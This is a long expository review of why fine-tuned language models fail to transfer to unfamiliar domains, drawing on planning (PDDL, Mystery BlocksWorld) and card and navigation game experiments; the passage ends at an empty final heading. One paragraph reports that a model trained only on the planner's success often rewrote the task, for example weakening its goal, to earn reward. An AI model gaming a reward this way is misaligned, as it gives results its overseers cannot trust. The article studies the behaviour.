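# Do fine-tuned language models learn symbols or reasoning? Explaining poor transfer to new domains

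## The hypothesis and its rivals

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to make a model better at one kind of work, such as school mathematics, programming or planning, often by training it on worked examples. The resulting model usually does well on new problems from the same source, but it often does badly on problems from another source, sometimes worse than before fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about why. One hypothesis is that the model learns the names, notation and formats of its examples but little of the reasoning behind them, so not much carries over when the symbols change.

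In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on planning problems from ten domains. The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for 0% of the problems from two domains it had never seen. If it had learned how to plan, it would probably have solved at least a few problems in the unseen domains.

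### What the training optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a problem $x$ with a reference answer $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that $y$ becomes more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the problem and the tokens before it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product. In the notation of Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, the loss is

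$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns. A reference token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing else enters. A correct answer that differs from the reference earns no credit.

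The reference often contains a chain of thought (CoT), which is the intermediate reasoning written out, followed by the final answer. In other datasets, it contains only the final answer. Studies that differ in this respect often reach different conclusions about transfer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, without using any reference text. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective as maximising the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ over problems $x$ and answers $y$ sampled from the model. In the variant used in the paper, the model generates a group of answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. An answer can use any wording that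 earns the reward. This contrast with SFT is behind the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025).

"Base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may have been trained only on general text, the kind used in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), or its developers may have already trained it to follow instructions. An instruction-trained model has more abilities to lose, so a drop in its scores combines the effects of that loss and any failure to learn something new.

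### Three meanings of "domain"

In-domain problems come from the same source as the training problems, and out-of-domain problems come from a different source. Studies differ a good deal in what they count as a different source.

Belcamino and colleagues use "domain" to mean a planning domain in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks to a computer. Each domain specifies the kinds of object, the facts that can hold of them, and the actions available, with their conditions and effects, so a new domain brings both new names and new rules. Ren and colleagues use the word to mean roughly a school subject. They train on mathematics and test on programming and science, where vocabulary, background knowledge and answer format all change but some habits of reasoning may stay useful. In one of their tests, Lin and colleagues change only the notation. Their model learns Sokoban, a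 puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, with the commands up, down, left and right, and then has to play it with the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The change of commands is the cleanest test of the symbol hypothesis, since only the symbols differ. A failure on a new planning domain could come from the names, the rules or both. The card game that Chu and colleagues use is a less clean test than it looks. Jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. This changes the sums as well as the notation, so a hand that made 24 in one way may need a different expression.

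### Cues and structure in a stacking problem

A symbolic cue is a name, keyword, notation or format that correlates with the right answer in training, but changing it would not change the problem. Reasoning structure consists of the relations and the procedure that determine the answer, whatever symbols are used.

The difference has a compact formal statement. Let $f$ be the model, as a function from problems to answers, and let $t$ be a consistent renaming, which replaces each symbol by a new one everywhere it occurs and never gives two symbols the same new name. A model that relies on structure satisfies

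$$f(t(x)) = t(f(x))$$

If the terms in a problem are renamed, its solution stays the same except for the new names. The renaming can change only words whose meaning the problem supplies, so words like "not" must stay the same. When a problem has several correct answers, a solver could give a different one after the renaming and still be right, so experimenters compare accuracy before and after the renaming instead of requiring the answers to match.

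Three blocks, A, B and C, start on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action, move(X, Y, Z), takes X off Y and puts it on Z. It requires that nothing is on X and, unless Z is the table, that nothing is on Z. Moving A onto B first is illegal because C is on top of A. Moving B onto C first is legal but puts another block above A. So C has to go to the table first, then B onto C, then A onto B.

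We can now replace every name with an arbitrary one, including those in the action's rule, so that "on" becomes `p_3`, "move" becomes `a_0`, the blocks A, B and C become `o_2`, `o_7` and `o_4`, and the table becomes `o_9`.

| | Ordinary names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table) | `p_3(o_4, o_2)`, `p_3(o_2, o_9)`, `p_3(o_7, o_9)` |
| Goal | on(A, B), on(B, C) | `p_3(o_2, o_7)`, `p_3(o_7, o_4)` |
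| Step 1 | move(C, A, table) | `a_0(o_4, o_2, o_9)` |
| Step 2 | move(B, table, C) | `a_0(o_7, o_9, o_4)` |
| Step 3 | move(A, table, B) | `a_0(o_2, o_9, o_7)` |

The right-hand column is harder for a human to follow, but it contains everything needed to find the plan. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests, includes a similar pair, BlocksWorld and Mystery BlocksWorld. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) says that Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the dynamics of the ordinary block problems but systematically renames the objects and predicates.

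Suppose the goal in every training problem happened to be a tower in alphabetical order, with A at the top. A model could then produce perfect plans by stacking from the last letter to the first, without using the stated goal. Alphabetical order would be a symbolic cue. If we swapped the names A and C in the problem above, this model would build the tower upside down.

A different model might have learned a domain template, a pattern that still works when the names change but only for the problem types seen in training. One such template is to put every block on the table and then build the goal tower from the bottom. In the example, this gives the same three moves. It works for any names and any number of blocks, so it passes the renaming test, but it doesn't help with delivering parcels by truck. It can also fail on block problems. If there are six blocks and the table has room for only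 three, the blocks can't all be put on the table, although plans that temporarily stack blocks on other towers would still work.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) studies simpler problems, where the label depends only on relations among symbols, such as whether two of them are the same. In one example, the text is `print("dog")` and the answer is `dog`. The test uses symbols absent from training. This is harder than it looks because the network has to keep track of a symbol it has not been trained on in this role, and may also have to output that symbol even though it was never an answer in the training data.

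### Why the loss does not favour structure

The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the reference answers in the training set, so two models that give those answers the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they behave differently elsewhere.

Suppose each answer is a single token, and a cue-based model and a structure-based model both give the reference answer probability 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. On a problem with new names, the structure-based model still gives it 0.95, while the cue-based model gives it, say, 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. If the training set has no renamed problems, the two models have the same training loss. If one training problem in ten has new names, the cue-based model's average loss rises to about 0.74 while the other's stays at 0.05, so training discourages reliance on the cue. This is why training with varied names is of interest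 both as a remedy and as a test of the hypothesis.

Lin and colleagues make the same point in terms of prompts. Their Sokoban prompts always declared the same four commands, and only the position of the boxes changed. The declaration never helped to predict the answer, so a model could ignore it and predict just as well. They call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

When a cue and reasoning give equal training loss, the loss favors neither, so the symbol hypothesis also needs the premise that cues are easier to learn. Some evidence supports this premise. In synthetic experiments in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), certain values of one input number correlated with the solution, and the models relied more on skipping reasoning steps on problems with those values. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, 2026) argues that examples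 which encourage shortcuts reduce training loss efficiently, so a falling loss curve will not reveal them.

Machine-learning researchers knew about this problem before they began fine-tuning language models for reasoning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases such as a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data from a different one. Their toy example is a network trained to sort stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The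 network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted the training images, so the images alone could not determine which rule the designers intended. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) connects this literature with more recent results on arithmetic in unfamiliar symbol systems, where language models fall back on associations they have already learned.

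Training on written chains of thought makes some shortcuts less useful, since a cue that gives away the final answer may not predict the twenty steps before it. But the model learns those steps through the same kind of loss as the answer, and it can lower that loss by learning how reasoning usually sounds. Yu and colleagues' claim that training on long reasoning "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures" is therefore too strong. Their survey cites work in which ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning scores substantially, which suggests that the models were imitating the form of reasoning.

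RL has the same problem, because it cannot distinguish between two strategies that earn the same reward, just as SFT cannot distinguish between two models with equal loss. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports an experiment in which RL trained an agent on mathematics problems and factual questions, with an irrelevant tag on some of the factual questions. When the tag later appeared on school mathematics problems, the measure of unnecessary web searches rose by 39.2. The reverse experiment, with a code-related tag on the mathematics problems, had almost no effect on one factual test set and a small effect on another. During training the agent had improved steadily at the factual questions and hardly at all at the mathematics, so perhaps an agent learns to rely on a cue only in tasks where it is improving.

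### Five explanations of poor transfer

Under the symbol hypothesis, a fine-tuned model's skill depends on the symbols of its training domain. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, call this "symbolic anchoring" and test for it in agents that call software tools. They replace a tool's name with a synonym or a random identifier, or add a meaningless suffix to it. They also keep a familiar name but change the description so that it forbids using the tool. An agent that still calls the tool is following the name rather than the description. A model can also depend on a style of phrasing. *TaskFrame* (2026), on game-playing agents, describes a fine-tuned model that answered 76.1% of four-option questions correctly where the wording was closest to its training data, against 70.1% for its base model. Where the wording was least familiar, it scored 17.0%, against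 35.6% for the base model. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfamiliar wording seems to have steered it towards wrong options.

Under the domain-template explanation, the model has learned real procedures that don't depend on specific names, but each procedure fits only one family of problems. The model therefore has nothing to apply to another family. The block-stacking recipe above is an example.

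The drift explanation attributes poor transfer to what the model lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves a model's outputs and internal representations away from those of the base model, which may weaken its abilities outside the training domain. In the literature that Lin and colleagues review, models trained with SFT tend to end up further from the base model than models trained with RL, and to forget more. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise describes SFT models as prone to over-specialise and lose robustness to new formats and domains. But in experiments on models that handle images as well as text, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds no decline on some benchmarks and mild drops on others, with larger drops when the training data came from heterogeneous sources. Its hypothesis is that models are less likely to forget when the training data is close to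 what they would have written themselves.

Ren and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation for poor transfer, that the model was trained too little or the base model was too weak to benefit. They trained models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems, going through the data eight times. Scores on several tests outside mathematics first fell and later rose above the base model's, so stopping early would have made transfer look like a failure. Their 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter one improved little or got worse, even in mathematics, and its answers stayed long-winded. However, Yu and colleagues point to another study in which out-of-domain performance rose first and then declined, possibly because its tasks were different.

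Finally, the model may reason correctly but express its answer in the wrong form. A Sokoban model may find the right move but write "up" where the new instructions require "1". Lin and colleagues therefore measure competence at the task separately from adherence to the instructions, and count how often an answer uses the permitted symbols, whether or not it is correct. Errors of expression are easy to confuse with the failure described by the symbol hypothesis, but under the full form of that hypothesis the model can no longer find the right move once the names have changed.

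The explanations make different predictions about three kinds of experiment.

| Explanation | Same problems, new names | New structures | After training with varied names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to symbols | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy collapses | Renamed problems recover; if symbols were the only obstacle, new structures improve too |
| Domain templates | Accuracy holds | Accuracy collapses | New structures still fail |
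| Drift | Accuracy falls below the base model's, where the base model could do the task | The same, on unrelated tasks as well | Little gain, unless the training also keeps the model closer to the base model |
| Too little training or too weak a base model | Low, but rises with longer training or a stronger base model | Low, but rises in the same way | Little gain without more training or a stronger base model |
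| Sound reasoning, wrong notation | Wrong by the new names, right by the old ones | Holds as long as the old notation still applies | Renamed problems recover |

Binding to symbols and wrong notation look the same in the first column and nearly the same in the last, so an experimenter has to score the same answers by the old names as well to tell them apart. Testing for drift requires a comparison with the base model, which many reports of poor transfer leave out. If the base model also scored zero on the new task, fine-tuning can't have destroyed an ability to do it. More than one explanation can be true. A model might be bound to its symbols and also have learned only templates, in which case training with varied names would fix the first problem and reveal the second.

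### What passing a renaming test establishes

If a model's answers depend only on the relations in a problem, renaming cannot change those answers, because the relations stay the same. Passing a renaming test is therefore necessary for reasoning that transfers. A large drop in score means that something besides structure affected the answers, but the fault may not be in the reasoning. The model may have the notation problem just described, or the arbitrary names may split into awkward tokens, as Belcamino and colleagues suggest may have happened in their own results. A drop of a few points is weak evidence for any explanation.

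Passing is not sufficient, as the recipe for stacking blocks shows, and the planning study provides a real example. Belcamino and colleagues trained a second version of their model on problems in which arbitrary names gradually replaced the ordinary ones. They chose new names for each problem, so `a_0` in one had no connection with `a_0` in the next. When tested with only arbitrary names, this version produced valid plans for 71.4% of problems from the training domains, so it could not have relied on ordinary names. On the two unseen domains it scored 0%, the same as the version trained on ordinary names.

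These results come from single runs of one small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, ten training domains and two test domains. The researchers suggest that transferable planning might need far more variety. The model could have learned templates for particular domains, or it could have learned a general planning skill that is too weak, in a model this small, to carry a plan through to the goal. Renaming the same problems again would not show which explanation is right.

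## Planning models tested on domains they never saw

Planning is a good setting for testing the symbol hypothesis because a program can check exactly whether a plan works, and an experimenter can change every name in a problem without changing its rules. Fine-tuned planning models clearly fail on unfamiliar domains, but the cause is harder to determine.

### How PDDL describes and checks a plan

A planning task in PDDL pairs a domain, which contains the general rules, with a problem, which lists particular objects, a starting state and a goal. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, use the example of Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. One of its actions, slightly simplified, looks like this:

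```
(:action load-truck
  :parameters (?package ?truck ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?place) (at ?package ?place))
  :effect (and (in ?package ?truck) (not (at ?package ?place))))
```

The words with question marks stand for any suitable objects. The precondition requires the truck and the package to be in the same place. The effect puts the package in the truck and deletes the fact that it was at that place.

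A state is a set of facts. Each action $a$ has a set of preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, a set of facts that it adds and a set that it deletes. Du, Wang and Hashimoto (2026), in *Lexical-Prior-Free Planning*, write the result of performing $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

If any precondition is missing from $s$, the action is illegal. A plan is valid if every action is legal in the state it is applied to and the final state contains the goal. Validity does not depend on what the names mean.

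In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, a language model's strategy for Logistics left out unloading a package from its truck at the airport. VAL, the standard checking program, rejected the resulting plan because a plane can load only packages that are at the airport, and this one was still in the truck.

A plan that is nearly right still counts as invalid. If a model chose the right action four times out of five, and any mistake made the plan invalid, only about 1% of its twenty-step plans would be valid. A model can therefore score 0% and still have a fair amount of partial skill.

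### Ten domains for training and two for testing

Belcamino and colleagues generated 4,000 random problems in each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A conventional planning program solved each problem, and the plan validator VAL checked the solution. They used four-fifths of the 40,000 problems for training and the rest for validation, and fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B on the training set for three passes. Given a domain and a problem, the model learned to output only the plan, so it had to choose its first action without writing out any reasoning.

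The main test had 100 new problems from each training domain. The transfer test had 250 problems from each of two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

The researchers also trained three variants. For one, the renamed version described earlier, they gradually switched the training problems to arbitrary names, choosing new ones each time.

The compact version kept the ordinary names but shortened the plan format. The model learned to write `move truck1 depot1 depot2` instead of `00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END`. A small program restored the missing parts before VAL checked the plan.

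The RL version started from the compact version after one pass through the data. It wrote several plans for each problem, and the reward for each plan depended on VAL's output: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an illegal action, and 0 for most other failures. RL training raised the score from 51.9% to about 80% within half a pass, but a full pass took roughly five times as long as a supervised pass.

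The percentages of valid plans, with a selection of the ten training domains, were as follows.

| Domain | Ordinary names | Renamed | Compact | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| BlocksWorld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
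| Rover (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefcase (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Did the model depend on names?

The 11.5-point drop under renaming doesn't establish that lexical cues contribute to performance, although Belcamino and colleagues write that it "confirms" this. The 71.4% score comes from a different model, which was trained and tested on renamed problems, so each model was tested on the kind of names it was trained on. To find out whether the original model depended on names, one would have to test it on renamed problems without retraining it.

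Most of the drop also comes from one domain, Maintenance, which accounts for 9.8 of the 11.5 points. Across the other nine domains, the average falls only from 81.2% to 79.3%, which could easily be chance, given one training run and 100 test problems per domain.

Some of the drop may reflect less training on arbitrary names. These names were introduced gradually, so only about half of the renamed version's training examples had them, the equivalent of one and a half passes through the data. The original model scored 62.0% after one pass and 75.2% after two, so we would expect a score near 70% after one and a half passes even if names made no difference. This comparison is rough because the examples with ordinary names probably taught the renamed version something too.

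The Maintenance result still needs explaining. Renaming removed both the meaning of the names and their consistency across problems. A model can store an action's rule in its parameters if the action always has the same name, but it has to read the rule from the prompt if the name changes every time. The researchers could not separate the two effects, though they suspect that consistent names were critical in Maintenance. Training with arbitrary names that stay the same in every problem would help settle this.

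The evidence from the compact format has similar weaknesses. BlocksWorld accounts for 8.6 of the 10.7 points lost, and its score was unstable even in the ordinary format, at 96%, 50% and 90% after successive passes. A score of 4% from a single run may therefore be partly due to bad luck in training. RL later raised the score to 92% in the same compact format, so the model could express good plans in it. The compact format also removes the step numbers, which may have helped the model keep track of its position in the plan. Like the arbitrary names, it also changes how the text is split into tokens, which may have affected the score.

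In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on planning problems in eight domains described in ordinary English. The model produced valid plans for 98.5% of new BlocksWorld problems and 100% of new Logistics problems. They then tested it, without further training, on versions of these two domains with the names changed. It scored 0% on both, and none of its plans was even legal. It often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains and ignored the problem in the prompt.

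This is much closer to what the symbol hypothesis predicts. The model probably had little ability to lose during fine-tuning, although Huang and colleagues don't report its score before fine-tuning. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, the newer Qwen2.5-7B, without training in planning, solved only 1% of Mystery BlocksWorld problems even with a chain of thought and up to six attempts. The skill that the older model gained from fine-tuning didn't extend to the new names.

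However, the new names in this test were misleading rather than arbitrary. They come from PlanBench, whose renamed domains use unrelated English words for actions and facts. Du and colleagues give "overcome" and "province" as examples. A model could therefore fail because the familiar names are gone or because the new words suggest something false.

Compared with Huang and colleagues' result, the 71.4% suggests that training with varied names can remove much of this dependence. But the renamed version may still have recognised its training domains, because renaming doesn't change the number of actions in a domain or the number of objects each action involves. The model could identify BlocksWorld from these numbers and apply a BlocksWorld template, which would be no use in Rover.

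### Legal plans that go nowhere

Belcamino and colleagues looked at the plans their models wrote for Rover and Briefcase. The syntax was correct, the actions had the right kinds of objects, and violations of preconditions were relatively rare. The models mostly looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The researchers describe this pattern without giving counts.

Wrong notation fits worst of the five explanations set out earlier, because the models used the notation of the new domains correctly. Full binding to symbols also fits poorly, because a model fully bound to symbols should fall back on the actions of its training domains, as Huang and colleagues' model did on renamed problems, or constantly break the new rules.

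The domain-template explanation fits better. The models seem to have learned something general about actions and preconditions, but they could choose actions that brought the goal closer only in domains they had been trained on. However, the loops would look the same if, as suggested earlier, a model this small had a general planning skill too weak to reach the goal.

Drift is hard to assess because the paper's main results include no score for the base model. The one indirect clue is that when the researchers tried to start RL from the base model, it earned rewards so rarely that they used a partly trained model instead. If the base model could seldom produce a valid plan in the training domains, it probably had little planning ability for fine-tuning to destroy.

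Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They count a plan as executable if it has more than three actions and all of them are legal, whether or not it reaches the goal. Their two unseen domains were Storage and Hanoi, which is based on the puzzle of moving discs between pegs.

| Training | Executable, unseen domains | Valid, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.1% | 0% |
| With shuffled descriptions | 75.5% | 0% |
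| Shuffled, stating each action's conditions and effects | 100% | 0% |
| Shuffled, restating the goal and counting steps left | 53.4% | 5.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning followed by RL | 23.0% | 12.5% |

Shuffling changes the order of the sentences that describe the actions, the starting state and the goal. The problem stays the same, but the model can no longer rely on where a piece of information usually appears. The large rise in executable plans suggests that the model had been using position as a cue, and that this caused many of its illegal actions in new domains. Validity did not improve, however. The model could now follow the rules of Hanoi and Storage but still couldn't solve a single problem. A plan can follow the rules without reaching the goal, for example by moving one disc back and forth between two pegs.

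The 5.5% is interesting because it came from training the model to restate its goal and estimate the remaining steps as it went along, and the other models seem to have failed at keeping track of the goal. Huang and colleagues consider the technique unsuccessful, with some reason. It cut the success rate on longer problems from 35.0% to 12.1%, and the gain in unseen domains disappeared when they combined the technique with the statements of conditions and effects. The result is at most weak evidence that following a goal is a separate skill that training can improve.

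RL did better, although the model still scored 0% on the renamed problems. In this experiment, an invalid plan earned partial credit based on the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a reference plan. RL also used a small set of longer problems from the eight training domains. To test the effect of this extra data, the researchers gave another copy of the model supervised training on the same problems. It scored 37.7% on the remaining long problems, against 41.5% for the RL model, so the extra data explains some but not all of the improvement there.

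Belcamino and colleagues' RL model, by contrast, still scored 0% in new domains. Their reward might be part of the reason. A legal plan that misses the goal earns slightly more than an illegal one, so when no attempt succeeds, training favours plans that are legal but miss the goal. The two experiments also differ in model size, test domains, and whether the problems are in English or PDDL, so the reward alone may not explain the difference in results.

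### How far the failure extends

The model produced no valid plans for 250 Rover problems, so we can be fairly confident that it would solve no more than about 1.2% of Rover problems from the same generator. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of 250 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{250}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.2%. The same bound holds for Briefcase.

The result is much weaker evidence about planning domains in general, because the experiment tested only two. Suppose the model could solve some problems in a fraction $q$ of all domains, and the researchers had picked their two at random. The model would fail in both with probability $(1-q)^2$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 78%. Testing more Rover problems wouldn't lower this probability. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and restrict their conclusion to their own setting.

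Other models' failures, such as those on Hanoi and Storage, make it less likely that Rover and Briefcase were unlucky choices. An earlier paper, *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (Li, Chen and Varakantham, 2024), trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8b on one domain and tested them on another. After training on 200 BlocksWorld problems, GPT-3.5 solved 72.4% of new BlocksWorld problems but 0.3% of Logistics problems. After training on 400 Logistics problems, it solved 45.8% in Logistics and 3.1% in BlocksWorld. Llama-3-8b solved 0% and 0.3% of problems in the domain it had not trained on.

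This study includes scores from before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had solved 0.7% of the Logistics problems and 3.6% of the BlocksWorld problems with four blocks, and Llama-3-8b had solved none of either. Fine-tuning on one domain did not improve the models' performance in the other. The researchers note that it sometimes made transfer worse, but the original scores were so low that they could hardly fall, and the differences amount to a few problems.

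Training on both domains together usually did no harm and sometimes helped. Llama-3-8b solved 10.3% of the Logistics test when trained on 200 Logistics problems alone, and 19.1% when 200 BlocksWorld problems were added. The two domains may share something that a model can learn. But the mixed training set was twice as large, and in four of the 14 comparisons the mixed data gave the lower score.

Even in familiar domains, fine-tuned models can fail when plans get longer. Huang and colleagues trained a model on problems with plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested it on plans of 17 to 32 in the same domains. Success in BlocksWorld fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. It held up best, at 66.0%, in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with and without allergies. The order in which the children are served doesn't matter there, so a longer plan mostly repeats the same kinds of steps. The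 model handled the allergies well but often left some children out.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell similarly as the number of blocks increased. After training on 1,000 four-block problems, Llama-3-8b solved 91.3% of new four-block problems, 46.4% of five-block problems and 15.0% of six-block problems. Training on five-block problems raised the six-block score to 39.2%. The block-stacking recipe described earlier works for any number of blocks, so the model either had not fully learned it or could not carry it out reliably over more steps. New names probably explain little of the decline, since the actions kept their names and only some of the colours that identify the blocks were new.

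### Meaningful, misleading and arbitrary names

Belcamino and colleagues could not separate familiar names from meaningful ones. Stein and colleagues came closer, although they did not fine-tune a model. They asked GPT-4o to write a Python program that would solve every problem in a domain. The model first wrote a strategy in pseudocode, then turned it into a program, and revised both after seeing errors on a few small problems. A successful program is a complete domain template, so the experiment tests whether a model can devise one for a given set of rules.

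For seven domains, the researchers made one version with new but sensible names and another with arbitrary names like `action_1`. In the sensible version of Ferry, for instance, a squirrel jumps between trees to move nuts. Over three runs, the programs solved an average of 76% of problems with the original names, 76% with the new sensible names and 35% with the arbitrary ones. For Ferry, the figures were 100%, 100% and 1%.

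GPT-4o therefore didn't need the specific words it might have seen in published solutions, but it often needed meaningful ones. It showed this dependence without any fine-tuning, so in testing the symbol hypothesis, a low score on arbitrary names after fine-tuning isn't enough to blame the fine-tuning. The averages cover only seven domains, and results vary a lot between them. In Delivery the programs solved every problem with all three sets of names, while in Hiking they did better with arbitrary names than with the original ones.

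Results are similar on Mystery BlocksWorld for models that write plans directly. Du and colleagues report success rates between 0% and 19.1% for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini, models from 2023 and 2024 that were not fine-tuned for the task. When a program simulated each plan and sent specific errors back for repair, all three reached between 46.2% and 48.0%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had trouble satisfying preconditions, whereas o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, more often failed to reach the goal. Its failures resemble the legal but aimless plans of the fine-tuned models.

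*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* reports the highest score on Mystery BlocksWorld in these studies. It used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate an English description into PDDL, and a conventional planner, rather than the model, then searched for the plan. The system solved 98% of ordinary BlocksWorld problems and 71% of Mystery problems. The same model without RL, using the planner's error messages to correct its translations, solved 85% and 43%. Training therefore reduced the gap between ordinary and misleading names from 42 points to 27.

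This is evidence that training can make a model less sensitive to names, but not that the model has learned to plan. The planner does the searching, which is what went wrong in Rover and Briefcase. The paper also treats Mystery BlocksWorld as in-domain, so the 71% score there isn't a result on an unseen domain. Success can also be misleading, because the planner solves whatever problem the model writes down. When the planner's success was the only reward, 35.7% of the solved translations had changed the original task, for example by weakening the goal. The full method, in which the model also learned to judge and repair its translations, reduced this to 6.4%.

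The trained model was also tested on tasks unlike those in its training. It scored 90% on ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, 48% on trip planning and 40% on calendar scheduling. GPT-4o with a chain of thought scored 66%, 8% and 34%. These are good results for a model with seven billion parameters, but they are compared with GPT-4o rather than with Qwen2.5-7B before training, so they don't show how much of the performance came from learning to write PDDL.

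## Games in which the symbols change their meaning

A new planning domain changes both the names and the rules, which makes the failures on Rover and Briefcase hard to interpret. In a simple game, an experimenter can redefine a few symbols in the prompt and leave almost everything else unchanged. Chu et al. and Lin et al. both did this, partly with the same card game, and reached opposite conclusions about SFT.

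### Where the slogan comes from

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In General Points, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions along a route through real streets in New York. It turns by naming a compass direction, such as northwest, in training, but has to choose between left, right, slightly left and slightly right in the test. The prompt always includes the current rule, and each task has a text version and a version with images.

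RL alone failed on the model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, because without SFT it wrote long, wandering answers that the checker couldn't use. The researchers therefore gave it some SFT first, then continued with either SFT or RL, using equal computation and only the training rule. Accuracy under the test rule changed as follows.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
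| General Points, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The General Points figures are the share of hands solved within the allowed attempts, and the V-IRL figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is a fair summary of this table if it means only that more SFT on one rule made the model worse under another rule, while RL on the same rule made it better. Chu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the problem lies in SFT itself rather than in its data. Their evidence is an extra experiment on General Points with more varied examples, which included mistakes and the checker's comments on them. Accuracy under the test rule still declined. But only the attempts were more varied. The face cards presumably kept their training values throughout, so the model could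 still ignore the part of the prompt that gives those values without making more mistakes in training.

The word "memorizes" is also stronger than the evidence supports. The paper defines memorisation as the capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples, but its tests measure accuracy under a new rule. A model can fail such a test without copying any training example.

The collapse in V-IRL, from 80.8% to 1.3%, may come from the model still answering in its training vocabulary rather than from a complete loss of the ability to navigate. The written directions use both vocabularies, as in "turn right to face northwest", where the correct answer is "northwest" in training and "right" in the test. In a failure printed in the paper, the model found the correct step in the directions but answered "northwest", although the prompt allowed only left, right and their milder versions.

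The commands for moving forward and stopping are the same under both rules, so a model with only this habit should get more than 1.3% of steps right. But a run ends when the model uses up its two attempts, and the routes printed in the paper begin with a turn, so such a model would usually fail before reaching the steps it could get right.

The changes in General Points are much smaller, and the gain from RL depended on retries. RL improved accuracy under the test rule by only 0.48 points with one attempt at each hand, and by 5.99 points with ten attempts and feedback after each. The printed test prompts give the face cards the values 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but 10 in the instructions on output format. This may be a mistake in the printed examples only. If the real prompts contained it, the model was following one of two conflicting instructions in some of the answers that used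 the old rule.

SFT also did badly in tests where no rule changed. After more SFT on images of black cards, accuracy on red cards fell from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%. Dependence on the wording of a rule can't explain the drop. In related tests with card images, more SFT made the model worse at recognising the cards.

### When to stop training

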